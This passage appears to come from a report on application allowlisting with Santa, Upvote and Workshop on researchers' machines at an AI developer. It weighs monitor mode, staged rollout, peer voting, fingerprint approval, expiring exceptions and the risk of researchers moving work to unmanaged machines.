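An organisation can prevent some blocks by spending a few weeks in monitor mode and approving common programs before it starts blocking unknown ones. Slides from MacSysAdmin, a conference for people who manage Macs, suggest that administrators approve about 80% of software this way and leave the other 20% for employees to vote on later. That looks like a rule of thumb for ordinary companies. Researchers use a lot of new software, so the share left for later is probably higher for them.

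During those weeks, the tool doesn't stop any new malware.

An organisation can also test a single rule this way. Santa's paid Workshop server offers an audit setting that allows a program to run but marks the event, so the security team can see what a new rule would block before enforcing it. The rest of the allowlist stays in force, so this gives up much less protection than putting the whole machine in monitor mode.

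Staged rollout limits how many people a mistake affects. Markowsky and White report that Google released each new version of Santa to 1% of machines, then 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of them. Machines that have not yet received the new version lack any security fix it contains.

A small first group chosen at random can easily miss a fault. At an organisation with 500 machines, 1% is only five. If a fault affects a kernel version that runs on ten of the 500, a random group of five has only about a 10% chance of including one of those ten. A better first group would include one machine of each important type, such as a Mac laptop and a Linux workstation with the newest GPU driver, all with owners who will report problems quickly.

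### Self-service approval

Even after a long monitoring period, researchers will need programs that nobody has approved. North Pole Security argues in *Social voting*, a page about its Workshop server, that the weak point of allowlisting is the queue of approval requests. It says Workshop can resolve these requests in minutes instead of days. The company is promoting its own product, but the example of 500 researchers suggests it has identified the right problem.

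An organisation can let trusted teams approve their own requests to run a program if it passes automated checks. Workshop compares the program with several malware databases and can also run the organisation's own checks, and the program must pass all of them. Sensitive departments can send requests to a manager or security specialist instead.

Self-service removes independent human judgement. Malware databases work well for common malware, but they may have no record of a state-grade implant that exists on three machines, or of a legitimate tool that a university group released this morning. The organisation has to decide whether to allow unknown programs, and approving all of them would remove much of the reason for having an allowlist.

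### Google's voting by colleagues

Google built a system called Upvote to share this work among its employees. Suh and Saltonstall (2021), in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection*, explain how it works on a Mac:

1. Santa blocks an unknown program, and Upvote shows the employee a report from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.
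2. The employee votes to allow the program.
3. When the votes reach a first threshold, the people who voted can run it, but nobody else can.
4. When the votes reach a second, much higher threshold, everyone in the company can run it.

Instead of voting for a program, an employee can flag it as malware, which suspends voting until an administrator reviews it. Administrators can approve a trusted publisher in advance, and employees can vote once for an app that contains many programs. Google later cut the delay between a successful vote and permission to run the program from up to ten minutes to a few seconds.

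Suh and Saltonstall acknowledge that voting carries some risk. If people approve malware, it can run only on the voters' machines until the vote count reaches the second threshold. Voting also stops a program that tries to start without anyone's knowledge, because someone has to request it first. Both are advantages, but the article doesn't report how often employees approved something harmful.

Voting would work less well against an attack aimed at one research team. Suppose the fake profiling tool from the earlier example does find slow spots in training code. The researcher recommends it to three colleagues, they find it useful, and all four vote for it. Users can judge whether a tool works, but few can tell whether it also copies keys. The first threshold would keep the tool off the rest of the company's machines, but the attacker may have been targeting only those four researchers' machines.

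Vote thresholds are also harder to set for small teams. If a program needs five votes and only three people work on the problem it solves, they have to ask strangers to vote or wait for an administrator. A threshold of one vote avoids this, but it is the same as self-service.

Voting can still suit people who use unusual software. Praetorian, a security company whose engineers write implants and download hacking tools, chose Santa and Upvote for its own machines. *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote Part 1* gives the company's aims as reducing the range of programs that could run, making employees more aware of what they used and building an inventory. Praetorian accepted that Python scripts would still run. An AI developer could reasonably adopt the same aims, though it would need other controls for most of its researchers' code.

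### Fingerprint approval and temporary monitor mode

Santa's fingerprint prompts can stop malware from starting programs in the background, but a prompt at every launch would soon become tiresome. An administrator can set a cooldown, during which one fingerprint also covers later launches. North Pole Security's example is 60 minutes for a powerful administrative command. During that hour, malware could start the same command without a prompt. The organisation should keep the cooldown short for any tool that can reach the GPU cluster.

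Fingerprint rules suit programs that people open a few times a day. Santa has to check these rules at every launch and can't reuse an earlier decision. A build may start a compiler thousands of times, so it needs a simpler rule for the compiler. A fingerprint proves only that someone is at the machine. A researcher who runs into two blocks a week would approve about a hundred programs a year, and might give the later ones very little thought.

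Santa's temporary monitor mode lets users run programs for a limited time without having each one approved. North Pole Security's *northpolesec/santa 2025.12* (2025), the release notes for the version that introduced the mode, says it is for people such as developers who constantly build and run new programs. Santa records each use of the mode and returns to lockdown mode when the time runs out.

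If a researcher turns on temporary monitor mode for 15 minutes four times a day, her machine is out of lockdown for one hour of an eight-hour day. Malware that Santa had blocked earlier could run if launched again during that hour, and it might keep running afterwards because Santa checks programs when they start. This is still much safer than a permanent exemption, and the mode's records give the EDR team a short list of periods to examine.

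### How exceptions accumulate

Google also let employees who found lockdown too burdensome ask to leave it, and moved their machines to monitor mode if the machines passed certain checks. Suh and Saltonstall advise limiting this to exceptional cases, by which they mean people who build and run new programs, but most researchers at an AI developer do that. If 350 of the 500 researchers had exemptions, lockdown would mainly protect the machines with the least valuable research on them.

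Exceptions tend to accumulate because researchers ask for the ones they need, but nobody has much reason to ask for their removal. If the security team grants five a week and removes none, it will have 260 after a year. If each exception instead expired after 13 weeks and the team renewed a third of them each time, it would have just under 100.

Old exceptions can also help intruders, as when CISA's testers at the federal agency used exempted folders to avoid monitoring.

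Giving each exception an expiry date is probably the most useful rule, as long as the security team warns the owner a week beforehand. Otherwise an exception might expire at midnight on Saturday and stop an experiment that should have run until Monday. Each exception should also list a person and a reason, because a reviewer can't easily remove one if nobody remembers what it was for.

Slowdowns also lead to exceptions. If EDR makes a build much slower, the quickest fix is to exclude the whole project folder, which carries the same risk. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive he worried that customers would start turning protections off if security software became slower. The security team could first exclude one kind of event from one trusted compiler and measure whether that fixes the slowdown.

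### Work on unmanaged machines

A researcher who faces a 30-minute wait for approval can often run the program immediately on her own laptop or a rented cloud server. These machines may not have EDR, disk encryption or the organisation's updates. If she copies research code or a login token there, the strict rule on her work laptop has made that code or token easier to steal.

Thiergart's remark about model weights on researchers' own hardware suggests that valuable work ends up there. It doesn't show that security delays are the reason, since cost, convenience or habit could also explain it.

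An organisation can collect better evidence itself by counting attempts to log in from unrecognised machines before and after it tightens an allowlisting rule, and by asking a few researchers what they do when Santa blocks something. Researchers will answer more honestly if nobody gets into trouble for what they say.

An organisation can refuse logins from unrecognised machines, but a researcher who needs to test an unfamiliar tool can still copy code to her own laptop. To give her somewhere else to test it, the organisation could offer workstations with few restrictions and public datasets, but no access to private code or the GPU cluster. Malware would run more easily on them, but there would be little for it to steal, and the security team could erase them every night. This works for trying out a new package, but less well for testing it on her own unpublished model, so requests to do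 that still need fast approval.
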